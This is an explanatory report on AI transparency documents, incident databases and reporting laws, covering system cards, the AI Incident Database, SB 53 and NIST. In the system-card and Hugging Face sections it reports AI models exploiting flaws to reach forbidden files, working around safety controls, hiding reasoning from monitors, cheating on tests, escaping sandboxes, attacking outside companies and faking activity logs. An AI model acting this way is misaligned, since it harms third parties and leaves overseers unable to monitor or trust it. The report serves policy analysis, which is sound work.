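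The questions about data closely resemble a datasheet, and there is some evidence that the two are connected. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) cites the datasheet paper among the research behind the index's original 100 indicators, and states that the AI Act's transparency requirements incorporated the first index. The index's makers have an interest in claiming influence, so a statement from the lawmakers would be stronger evidence. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) combined model and data cards with the duties in a draft of the act, which shows that the cards and the duties are compatible but not that one came from the other.

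### A system card from 2026

Mitchell and colleagues imagined a model card of one or two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has more than 200, which shows how far the documents have changed. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released a successor in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

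| Section of the 2018 form | What became of it in the 2026 card |
|---|---|
| Model details | Partly survived: developer, version and date, but no size or architecture in the account of training |
| Intended use | Mostly moved to a separate usage policy |
| Factors | Survived for tasks and settings, shrank for groups of people |
| Metrics | Expanded into many measures of ability, safety and behaviour |
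| Evaluation data | Dozens of named benchmarks, along with in-house tests |
| Training data | One paragraph |
| Quantitative analyses | Expanded greatly, but arranged by danger or task |
| Ethical considerations | Grew into chapters on misuse, safeguards and alignment |
| Caveats and recommendations | Survived, for example in sections on blind spots and reliability |

The paragraph on training data mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic says it removed duplicates, filtered the data and respected websites' instructions to its crawler. The paragraph doesn't give the amount of data, name the datasets or describe which groups appear in them, so it falls short even of the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues suggested for proprietary data. Anthropic also writes that it believes in fair pay for the people who help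 to train and test its models, but a datasheet would state how much they earned. A later section is titled "training data review" but covers how the model behaved during training, including whether it cheated.

The card mostly leaves out results by group, which model cards were originally meant to report. It has three pages on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in its answers but not whether it works equally well for everyone who uses it. The sections on multilingual performance come closer to the original idea, since languages divide users into groups, and Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language. But the card has no section on error rates by race, sex or age.

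Some of this change is justified, because a face classifier has one job and a clear error rate, while people use a chatbot for thousands of tasks, and the company may not know who they are. But the reason for breaking down results still applies, including to catastrophic risk. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in the languages that make up 95% of a test, but only 65% in the rest. Its average refusal rate would be 97.3%, but an attacker would switch to one of the other languages. Anthropic breaks down some results by setting, reporting separately on how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads while coding, using a computer and browsing the web.

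Most of the new material concerns risks that the 2018 form had no specific section for. The card has 31 pages on the risks covered by Anthropic's policy for catastrophic harm, 14 on hacking and 49 on alignment. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Another 27 pages cover the model's welfare, which is even further from the form's original purpose.

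Some of the findings are unflattering. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. An outside tester saw it exploit a software flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. Readers can learn much more about loss of control from these results than from a 2018 card, but they may learn less about discrimination.

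### Do the documents help outsiders?

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* by Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024). They interviewed 19 people who worked on AI policy or advocacy, 13 from civil society and six from law and regulation. In hour-long sessions in 2023, the participants described what they would want to know about an AI system. They then chose a type of document, such as a model card, a datasheet or one of Meta's system cards, commented aloud on a completed example, and discussed how to improve such documents.

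The participants valued the documents but saw four barriers to using them to protect people:

- Companies wrote mainly for their own needs, so people affected by a system might not understand the information or be able to act on it.
- Companies could publish documents for their best products and keep quiet about the ones that most needed scrutiny.
- Disclosure could become a substitute for fixing or withdrawing a harmful product.
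- Warnings about limitations could shift responsibility from the developer to the user.

One researcher was glad that model cards addressed the errors *Gender Shades* had exposed, but worried that companies would treat accuracy as the only problem: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." The researcher thought companies avoid disclosing such risks because their lawyers worry about liability if the company admits knowing about a harm. An attorney who read Microsoft's notes on software for detecting sentiment in text thought the software's limitations were so serious that listing them wasn't enough.

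Several participants wanted to know who had decided what problem the software should solve, how the company rewarded its staff, and what it paid its data workers. They also wanted to see documents for unfinished products, while the products could still be changed.

These interviews show what experienced readers think of the documents, but not whether the documents changed any decision. Sixteen of the participants were in the United States, and the researchers did the work at Microsoft. Some people they approached refused on moral grounds to join research funded by a technology company, so the sample may be too favourable to industry. The interviews also predate the long system cards of 2026. Those cards partly address the complaint that companies hide their problems, but a 200-page document is probably even harder for an ordinary user to act on.

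SB 53 makes it harder for companies to report only on their best products, since it requires a report for every newly released frontier model. Models that a company uses only internally don't need a public report, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. This suggests that some developers consider a model's card when choosing a model. Downloads are weak evidence of whether regulators or the public use the cards, because neither group chooses models this way.

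In 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduced those risks.

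The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But six companies that appeared in both years also lost points, from two for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and some had stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

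Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people used their models and the effects on society. They published many test results, but often without enough detail to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

A high score doesn't mean a company is safe. Developers could earn points for disclosing their water use or organisation chart, and ten of the 100 indicators dealt directly with a model's risks and the measures taken against them. The index also can't be used to judge what the new laws have achieved, because it appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. It covered models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model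 developers* (2025). Companies that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than the others, but companies that were already more transparent may have been more willing to sign.

### Can a company report on itself?

Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card and interpreted the results itself. In one test, a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but the company judging them had a product to launch.

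Mitchell and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits. Gebru and colleagues similarly warned that a datasheet doesn't prove what is in a dataset.

Defenders of such documents argue that a fixed form makes omissions visible. The early history of the transparency index supports them. The first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on what they had already published, and the average was 37 out of 100. For the next edition, the researchers asked companies to report on the same 100 indicators. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them, and several disclosed the computing power behind their main models for the first time. The later fall in scores suggests that this pressure doesn't last unless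 the law requires disclosure.

System cards have no fixed form, so a missing test is easy to overlook. Outsiders have to make their own comparisons. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, for example, turns 28 cards from nine developers into a set of trading cards. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones. The two laws each solve only part of the problem, since Europe has a detailed standard form that the public mostly can't see, while California requires a public report but leaves most of its design to the company.

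One company's cards can still be useful as a series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, followed the section numbers of Anthropic's November card, focused on what was new, and strongly disputed its treatment of one risk from autonomous AI. Old cards also record promises. In February, Anthropic corrected its card for Opus 4.6, which had misquoted a commitment from the previous model's card.

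The cards also give auditors specific claims to check. Anthropic reported that its September model worked around safety controls, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If it monitored 100 million outputs, there could have been almost 10,000 cases. An auditor could ask for the total, read a sample of the cases and test whether the monitoring would have caught others. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that outsiders can use a company's document to challenge its reasoning.

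Whoever does this work also needs a reason to do it well. Bova et al. used a mathematical model to study a market in which the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. In the model, paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour was self-defeating, because companies behaved safely when they faced a good auditor, which left the auditor with nothing to catch and no reason to invest in better methods. Bova et al. recommended paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have found. The model is theoretical and assumes that companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave.

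SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and adds a fine of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. This gives companies a reason to report their tests accurately, but much less reason to run tests that might produce unfavorable results, unless their own published safety frameworks already commit them to it.

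## Can incident reporting catch the failures that come before a catastrophe?

A developer decides which tests to run and how to describe them in its system card, but it has less control over what the public learns when a system fails in real-world use. Incident reporting starts from those failures. The best-known collection of incidents is Sean McGregor's AI Incident Database. By 2026, journalists, standards bodies and the designers of frontier audits were using it.

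### How a failure becomes a record

Anyone can submit a report to the database, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's own disclosure. Editors then decide whether it describes an incident, which means an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

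1. Did a specific event happen?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Third, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A company's leak of data collected to train AI doesn't count if ordinary access controls were to blame. The harm doesn't have to be severe. A false citation in a court filing can qualify even if the lawyer later corrects it. But a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users doesn't qualify unless it causes further harm, such as interrupting emergency care.

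Several articles about one event become one incident with several reports attached. Editors label who developed the system, who used it, whom it harmed and which technology was involved. They pair specific names with general classes, so an accident involving Waymo also appears under developers of automated driving systems. They are not allowed to guess who developed a system, for example from the style of a fake image.

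Some records also have a more detailed classification. *Lessons for Editors* describes two schemes, one for types of harm and one for the technical causes of failures. By September 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, but volunteers and researchers had applied the scheme for causes to only 188 incidents. Press reports seldom include the causes, which are what engineers most need to know.

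The AI Incident Database has grown quickly since then. Its incident numbers had passed 1,600 by the end of July 2026, though that isn't an exact count because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. People are also using more AI, so the growth doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Any total also depends on how editors separate one incident from the next. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* asks whether that was one incident or a separate one for every family, and when it ended, given that some children went into foster care. A popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake with thousands of people. The editors therefore let one record include "variants", meaning further events that involve the same system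 and similar causes and harms.

### Influence on the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, set up an expert group on AI incidents and in 2023 launched a monitor that searches the news and classifies incidents automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD also produced a common reporting framework that countries can adopt while fitting their responses to their own laws.

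McGregor writes that his team helped lay the foundations for this OECD framework, which he says led two standards bodies, ETSI in Europe and the international organisation ISO, to begin work on incident standards. He has a stake in this account and belongs to the OECD's network of experts. *Lessons for Editors* also mentions contributions to intergovernmental definitions, but McGregor co-wrote that paper too. The OECD has also influenced the editors, who planned to align their category for potential harms with the OECD's "hazards".

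The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, has since held closed discussions about what institutions the world needs to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents. It described the discussions as building on the OECD's incident monitoring and reporting. If McGregor's account is right, a project that began with incidents such as unsuitable YouTube videos and mistranslated posts has indirectly contributed to planning for catastrophes.

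### Why companies and governments stayed away

McGregor had expected companies and governments to build their own databases and share the contents, but in June 2026 he wrote that this network had not developed as he hoped. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise found that most of the database's top contributors came from civil society. They compared nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and dams, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

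McGregor blames liability for the companies' absence. Someone who sues over a defective product has to prove harm, and a company's candid account of how its AI hurt somebody could help prove it. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. The companies that best understand a failure therefore have the strongest reason not to write it down. They do collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

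He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn little from it, and an injured person might find it harder to prove a case.

McGregor thinks the obstacle for governments is political. They have decades of experience coordinating information about software vulnerabilities, which both companies and the public want fixed. Collecting data on harms is harder because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. He therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and broaden the collection once they have the capacity.

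Frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities, though details of how they use the agreement are unclear (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, argued for stronger channels in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which covers loss of control as well as misuse. This sharing is a partial exception to McGregor's judgement, but it doesn't give the public a record of failures.

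### What a security-first system would miss

A government that followed McGregor's advice would at first collect nothing about the Dutch families, biased hiring software or a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a teenager's suicide. The communities that built the early audits would gain little from this first stage. They could wait a long time for the broader system, because liability would still give companies a reason to oppose it.

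Some warnings of catastrophe could also fall outside the system, depending on how it defines a security incident. Wei and Heim use the term for cases where outsiders compromise an AI system. That definition would exclude a model that deceives its own developer, or an agent that attacks another company on its own initiative. The database's guide uses a wider definition that also covers systems with unsafe permissions. A government that starts with security incidents would need to cover AI systems' own actions against others as well as attacks on those systems.

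### Near misses

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, made the main technical objection to relying on databases like McGregor's. They wrote that these databases record tangible harms from systems already in use, don't track near misses or vulnerabilities, and focus comparatively little on catastrophic risk.

This criticism was partly unfair. The database's definition of an incident includes near harm, and one of its earliest records concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) had also conceded that the definition was "eventy", meaning that something had to happen before editors could record it. They added a category called "issues" for harms that had not yet occurred.

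The database's rules exclude many of the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. A near harm normally counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record an incident if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Errors that stay inside testing don't normally count either. These rules make sense for a record of harm in the world, because otherwise every safeguard that worked would produce an incident.

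Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages. The table illustrates each stage with an imaginary AI agent that breaks rules to finish its tasks.

| Stage | Imaginary example | Treatment under the database's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, a condition that could lead to harm | The agent tends to ignore restrictions | An issue, if somebody publishes evidence of it |
| Situation, a hazard exposed to an outside environment | The developer runs the agent on a network with a route to the internet | An issue at most |
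| Near miss | The agent attacks another company, whose staff block it | An incident |
| Near miss | The developer's own safeguards stop the agent | Usually not an incident |
| Harm event | The agent breaks in | An incident |

A safety researcher would badly want to know about the fourth row, since it shows that the agent tried and how close it came. But changing the rules wouldn't be enough, because the database relies on public sources and a company can keep secret a near miss inside its own network.

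### Will smaller failures come first?

People who favour incident reporting often point to aviation. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry studies its own failures. Near misses are useful because they are so common. Paper Notes' summary of Wei and Heim's paper gives an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event, and mentions hospital studies in which 82% of safety events injured nobody and fewer than 1% caused serious injury.

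Suppose a fault produces *k* near misses for every catastrophe, in random order, and people report each near miss with probability *q*. There are then *kq* reported near misses per catastrophe on average, so the chance that at least one report arrives before the first catastrophe is *kq*/(*kq* + 1).

| Near misses per catastrophe | 1% reported | 10% reported | 91% reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% | 97% | over 99% |
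| 10 | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 48% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 91% figure comes from a study, cited by Wei and Heim, of how often people reported collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The FAA also runs eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

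If near misses are common, even poor reporting will probably produce a warning. If they are as rare as catastrophes, even reporting as good as aviation's would have less than a 50% chance of producing one. Nobody knows how many near misses would precede an AI catastrophe. There could be none if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed in causing one, and then no reporting system could help. AI models also change faster than aircraft, so a near miss with one model may reveal little about its successor. Finally, a report helps only if somebody understands it and acts in time.

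### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

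According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and a database, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it released. The agents also compromised a customer's account at a second company, Modal Labs.

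The public learned about the attack because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that they were its own. Fortune (2026) reported that many questions remained unanswered that week. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker defences, or one that preferred to stay quiet, outsiders might have heard about it much later.

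The break-in is a useful test of the argument from aviation because it was, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public. Smaller failures did come first. METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. In April, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped from an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then went further than asked.

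OpenAI had its own warnings. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, the month its agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of the hijacking only in September, from Reuters. The *New York Times* reported that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was doing too little about security.

Precursors existed, at least for this sort of failure, but outsiders learned about some of the most relevant ones too late. If developers had been required to report near misses, a regulator might have learned of the events in May before July. The requirement might also have failed, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and the *Washington Post* found that OpenAI's staff had overlooked the agents' behaviour for weeks. Public knowledge of other failures, such as the escape in April, didn't prevent the attack either.

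### Who had to report it?

| Rules | Position in July 2026 | Did the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Automatic, from news reports | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Not in force, and uses California's definition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Not in force, and uses California's definition |
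| EU's AI Act | Duties in force, but enforcement yet to begin | OpenAI notified the authorities |

The database includes the case as incident 1604. Its record, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, has 12 reports attached and lists both companies as harmed parties. The rule excluding failures in testing didn't apply, because the harm had spread beyond the test. If OpenAI's safeguards had stopped the agents before they reached the internet, the editors would probably have had to leave the case out, even though the agents' behaviour would have been almost as alarming.

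The OECD's monitor also classed the break-in as an incident, but created at least five entries for it under different titles. They range from *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) in July to *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) in September, which also covers the German website. Anyone who used the monitor's totals to measure a trend would count one attack several times. The database's human editors avoided this by attaching later articles to the original record, and a government reporting system would need to do the same.

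SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery and applies only to a "critical safety incident". An analysis by the California Assembly describes a separate duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The main obstacle in this case was the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A stolen model or a loss of control doesn't qualify by itself.

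The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident qualifies only if it happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to cheat on OpenAI's test, which is arguably deceptive. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local later reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the law's wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking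 inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so a company could argue that it was far from causing mass death. A developer also has to answer all these questions before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help officials answer them.

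At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable aim, but in this case the AI company's own models attacked somebody else. Similar incidents involving Anthropic and Meta weren't covered by the law either.

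New York's and Illinois's laws will not close this gap when they take effect. Arnold and Llerena found that both define a critical safety incident as California's does. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours makes no difference for events that companies don't have to report. The San Francisco Public Press reported that an earlier version of New York's bill was broader and covered cases with only the potential for serious harm.

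GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe. OpenAI may have done so as a precaution rather than because the law required it. The EU's code of practice gives developers that have signed it two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In September, an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor said that the EU was investigating.

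Even some proposals designed for catastrophic risks would have missed this case. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) used nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as precedents and recommended compulsory reporting of AI threats to national security. But it dealt with incidents that occur after a system is deployed, whereas one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased and the other was taking an internal test.

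State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, including its cybersecurity protections during development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

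### What would a better law require?

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published its brief in September 2026. In it, Zaheed Kara recommended seven reforms to the American state laws and the EU's rules. The right-hand column gives the likely effect of each reform in a case like this one.

| Reform | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials would hear about an escape that a developer contained before anybody suffered |
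| Include failures in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI could not have relied on the fact that this was a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Investigators would not depend on the company's permission |
| Make it easier to trace agents to whoever runs them | Hugging Face might have known sooner whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could check what happened even if agents had tampered with some logs |
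| Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports | Developers would have less reason to fear that a report would help somebody sue them |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers could correct the same weakness |

The reform on investigations addresses an obvious weakness in this case. OpenAI voluntarily let in outside investigators but limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. As a result, their report explained much more about the agents than about the company.

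Existing state laws require incident reports to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to learn from these reports how hard it was to escape the sandbox, what incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Knowing about any earlier incidents would have been especially useful here.

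Requiring reports of every near miss could overwhelm a small office with paperwork. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for brief reports on a wide range of events and reserving the demanding requirements for the most serious ones. Companies could report many events periodically, sometimes combined and with names removed. The reporting duty also needs minimum standards for risk assessment, because a company that has to report only what its assessments find can avoid reporting by assessing less.

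Safe harbours are harder to design because incident reporting has two conflicting aims, which Wei and Heim call learning and accountability. People report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, but victims and the public may reasonably want somebody to be punished. Few systems in other industries achieve both aims, so Wei and Heim suggest separate channels. For example, American pilots can report problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports, according to the newsletter of the company TinyFish.

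That kind of confidential channel could suit a laboratory whose model almost escaped, but people harmed by an algorithm would still need a public record and a way to complain. Both systems need clear definitions and trained editors, but opposite rules about names, publication and blame.

Kolt and colleagues proposed another way to persuade developers to take part, which is to share information about risks only with those that contribute their own. This gives competitors a reason to be open with one another. But the developer with the most to hide might also be the most willing to go without the others' information.

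### Bills in Congress

H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would create a federal reporting programme. Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it in the House on June 18, 2026, a month before the break-in became public. NIST would run the programme in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency. It would agree on definitions with companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and set up a national database or adapt an existing one.

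The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) deals with "flaws", which it defines as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because a flaw doesn't require harm or malicious intent, the definition could cover an agent's tendency to ignore restrictions before the agent has hurt anyone. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Incident Database's category of incidents covers such a tendency at that stage.

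Reporting would be voluntary, though, so OpenAI could have kept its problems in May to itself. For incidents, as opposed to flaws, the bill only has NIST bring people together to consider a voluntary process and judge whether it would be worth the cost. They would have to distinguish security incidents from safety incidents, as McGregor recommends. He welcomed the bill because starting with voluntary reporting could extend existing security practices to AI and leave room to cover other kinds of harm later.

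A second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, followed a week later and would make reporting compulsory. According to the bill tracker PRIA, developers of covered models would have to report a reportable incident within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had happened. They would have to describe any safeguards that had failed and what they were doing about it.

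*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

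## Can one regulator oversee both kinds of risk?

Under any reporting bill Congress revives, officials will have to identify the reports that matter and act on them. H.R. 9333 would give much of that work to NIST, which has measured bias in face recognition and also houses the US government's centre for testing frontier models. NIST's history is the best available evidence on whether an agency can use the same capacity for both kinds of risk.

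Some parts of regulator capacity are easier to share than others:

| Part of capacity | Useful for both kinds of risk | Useful mainly for one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Lawyers, investigators and statisticians | Specialists in biological weapons, or in employment law |
| Technical skill | Designing a fair test and judging what its results prove | Drawing out an ability that a model may be hiding, or measuring gaps between groups |
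| Access | A right to demand records and examine a system | Secure facilities for companies' secrets, or applicant data from thousands of employers |
| Legal powers | Ordering a company to fix a fault, and fining it | Stopping a model before its release, or compensating a rejected applicant |
| Budget | Offices, recruitment and computing | Most spending on individual cases |

A regulator doesn't use up its legal powers or rights of access by exercising them, but its staff time and money are limited, so it could have authority over both kinds of risk and still police only one.

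### From face recognition to frontier models

NIST has tested face recognition since at least 2000, largely to help security and law-enforcement agencies. In December 2019, its researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published a study of how accuracy varied between demographic groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from government files such as mugshots and visa applications.

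The most serious problem was false positives, in which the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms made this mistake 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. At the top of that range, an algorithm that wrongly matches white faces once in 100,000 comparisons would wrongly match Asian or African American faces once in 1,000.

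Only a government could easily have assembled so many photographs. But NIST couldn't make companies take part, and Amazon, which was selling face recognition to the police, did not submit its software.

In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework at Congress's request. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. In it, NIST asks them to assign responsibility for risks, identify who a system might harm, measure those risks and decide what to do about them. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness, with harmful bias under control. NIST also advises organisations to stop developing or using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Its companion document on generative AI, published in July 2024, includes both harmful bias and help with chemical, biological or nuclear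 weapons in a single list of 12 risks.

These documents show that one agency can write general guidance on both kinds of risk. They are much less useful to an official who must determine whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. Its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had worked on fingerprint quality at NIST and then led the development of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from the community focused on catastrophic risk. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the organisation whose evaluation team became METR.

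The institute also kept NIST's practice of writing voluntary guidance in consultation with companies and outside experts. Its tests have less in common with NIST's face-recognition tests, which compare software's answers with a known identity. Testers of frontier models try to discover what a model can do, often without an answer key. NIST had no regulatory authority to pass on. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed voluntarily in August 2024 to give the institute access to their models, as face-recognition companies had voluntarily taken part in NIST's tests.

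The two lines of work have since separated. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) showed the institute's successor and the Information Technology Laboratory, which tests face recognition, as separate branches of its AI work. The successor's five focus areas covered spreading and securing American AI and tracking competition with China, but not discrimination.

### Did catastrophic risk push out everything else?

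Civil-rights and technology groups had worried about something like this from the start. In March 2024, soon after the institute's first leaders started, Data & Society, which studies technology's social effects, signed a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Other signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and Public Citizen.

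They argued that addressing theoretical risks begins with addressing the ways AI already hurts people, and they wanted "AI safety" to cover the whole range of algorithmic harms. They also asked for evidence-based methods of identifying, measuring and reducing harm. They didn't ask the institute to ignore catastrophic risk, but they warned that attention to speculative risks should not compromise NIST's scientific integrity.

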